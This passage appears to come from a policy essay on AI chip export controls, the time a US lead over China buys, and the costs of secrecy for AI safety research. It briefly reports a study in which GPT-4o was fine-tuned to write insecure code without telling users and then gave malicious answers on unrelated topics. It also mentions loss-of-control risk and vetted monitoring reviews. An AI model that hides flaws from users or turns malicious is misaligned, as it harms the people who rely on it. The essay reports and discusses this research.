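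The result is mixed on customers and traceability. A single chip fits in a suitcase, but a running data centre with thousands of them draws enough power to attract attention. In 2024 CNAS estimated that Chinese buyers might be able to smuggle anywhere from thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025. That is trivial beside American production, which the Institute for Progress, cited by Feith, expects to equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. But the same estimate gives China's Huawei only the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, so 50,000 smuggled chips of that quality would add roughly a third to four-fifths to Huawei's output. Accusations that a company used banned chips are also hard to settle. In July a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026).

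The best recent evidence that limited access to chips slows AI development comes from Moonshot. People familiar with the company told Reuters in November 2026, in the report that The Business Times carried, that it usually leaves six months between major releases and would need at least twice as long without any overseas computing. That would be a large effect for a single rule, but it is a forecast from anonymous sources, made a week after the rule took effect, and it concerns a complete cut-off that may never happen. Doubling the interval would also not necessarily halve progress, since a company that releases less often may improve more each time.

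China could also concentrate the chips it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, but argued that the decisive question was whether China could gather enough of them in one place. A project with 200,000 accelerators would use about 4 percent of China's stock. Many of those chips are weaker than American ones and belong to companies that would not want to give them up, though a determined government could probably overcome the companies' reluctance. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting how widely a country uses AI than at stopping it from attempting one very large project.

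A keystone also loses its value once the buyer learns to make it. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, another CSIS study, warned that the 2025 rule might encourage the alternative, China-centred supply chain it was supposed to prevent. Huawei's output suggests that such a supply chain is still far off. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the logic of chokepoints still applies cleanly to AI and complains that Washington's frequent policy changes disrupt the plans of allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. When the aim is to slow a rival state, chips are easier to control than techniques or expertise, but techniques determine how much the rival can do with the chips it has.

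### What a lead buys

The usual safety argument for slowing a rival is that it allows the leader to slow down too. A simple model shows how much time this could gain. Suppose that the leading country is L months ahead and cuts its pace to a fraction f of what it was, while the follower advances at a fraction r of the leader's old pace. The follower draws level after L / (r − f) months. Compared with the leader's old schedule, the world has by then gained

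extra time = L × (1 − f) / (r − f) months.

If the follower keeps going at full pace, r is 1 and the extra time is always L, however much the leader slows down. A six-month lead gives six extra months. If controls halve the follower's pace, the same lead gives 12 extra months to a leader that stops altogether, and 18, spread over two years, to one that continues at a quarter of its old pace. A leader that slows to half its old pace can stay ahead indefinitely. Slowing the follower is therefore worth more than the months it adds to the lead, provided that the leader slows down too. If it does not, the safety gain is close to zero.

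If the leader slowed, a follower would have less to copy, which would lengthen the extra time. The model leaves this out. It also treats each country as a single developer, but an American laboratory a few weeks ahead of its American competitors could not slow down for long unless they did the same.

People then have to use the time that a lead gives them. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A lead gives software makers time to repair such flaws. But Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI systems find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and the attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

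The value of a lead for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, depends on how long that work will take. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that laboratories must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up, and must "make wise use of the time we gain". In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices developers and societies make. On this view, a moderate slowdown could help a good deal, and a lead over authoritarian states makes it feasible.

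Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. The model supports Lifland's claim that the lead is too short. If alignment needs five more years, a six-month lead is a tenth of the time required, and even the 18 months in the favorable case are less than a third.

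Others object to giving up any of the lead. Leavy (2026) makes this case in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), attributes the proposal to a wish to keep American companies dominant. The newspaper has its own interests, but it fairly observes that the companies calling for a slowdown are still adding computing power and releasing new models.

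The opposite criticism is that seeking a lead speeds up the race. Abiri argues that when leads disappear within months, a country that gives up safety rules to gain one trades lasting protection for temporary speed, and that every country becomes more vulnerable when they all do this. Barnett and Scher, who favor an international halt, rated four possible futures on four risks. They rated a US national project to dominate AI low on misuse but high on loss of control, war and authoritarian lock-in. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, or threaten to. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one.

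Abiri's criticism applies more to a country that gains its lead by racing than to one that gains it by slowing others. Yet controls can provoke a race too. Yu (2026) reports that the dispute over Moonshot's chips and training methods has put cooperation between the US and China at risk (*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). If Lifland is right that only an agreement could buy enough time, a control that gains a year but prevents the agreement does more harm than good. Lifland would avoid this by negotiating first and pressuring China only if that failed, but Washington has already applied the pressure. It could still offer to relax the chip controls in exchange for inspections, although after several reversals in four years China might reasonably doubt that the offer would last.

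### What secrecy costs

Controls on know-how can also hinder the safety work that the extra time is meant to allow. Laboratories may, for example, withhold methods that make models safer because some of them, such as training on human feedback, also make models stronger. This matters little to a country that only wants to stay ahead. But if the fear is an uncontrolled system that could come from any laboratory, everyone is better off when the most careless developer has the best safety methods.

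Selective sharing is the natural reply, and it has a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Kennedy administration officials described the idea publicly, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. In the 1990s, however, the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks, because the engineering details, unlike the general idea, could have revealed too much about American warheads. AI laboratories will probably face the same difficulty. They can publish a test for deception or a way of monitoring an agent fairly freely, but a full account of how they trained a model to behave well may also reveal to a competitor how they made it capable.

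Outside scrutiny suffers as well. In February 2025, researchers working mostly outside the leading laboratories trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers found the same effect in open-weight models, and OpenAI later investigated it. Because outsiders could alter the models and publish what they found, developers learned of a hazard they might otherwise have missed for some time.

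Vetted access can replace part of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's assessment of whether its AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessment relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen of its questions. Such an arrangement can let reviewers find flaws in an argument without making the secret evidence public. But a few invited experts with limited time will try fewer unusual ideas than several hundred experts with open access would, and everyone else has to take the reviewers' conclusions largely on trust.

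Secrecy also concentrates power. If only a handful of people in two or three companies know how the strongest systems work, legislators and the public have little basis for challenging them, and an official who controls those companies has a great deal of power. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the dangers of a national project. The computing shortage also concentrates power because rising chip prices, CNAS warns, may shut out researchers and scientists. Strict secrecy can also unsettle relations between states. Barnett and Scher point out that mutual deterrence would require security strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see one another's progress.

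Advocates of secrecy can answer that open release does not solve the problem of concentrated power if it also arms criminals. This argument is strong for the weights of the most dangerous models but weaker for research methods, most of which a small group could not use. A laboratory can keep its weights secret and still publish its safety research, its tests and the failures it discovers.

In the 1980s, a National Academies panel argued for openness on the grounds that the West could keep its technological lead only through continued progress, which depended on an active and full exchange of technical information within the United States and among Western countries. Safety research similarly advances when people can test and correct one another's work. But the panel was defending exchange among allies, and an exchange meant to prevent uncontrolled AI would have to include rivals.

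Publishing methods after a delay could reduce several of these drawbacks. Training methods become outdated quickly, so a laboratory that published each one after a year would give up little of its lead, and outside researchers could eventually check how its models came to behave as they do. Delayed publication would not suit a method that lets a small group draw dangerous abilities out of a downloaded model, because such a method stays dangerous long after the leading laboratories have adopted better ones.
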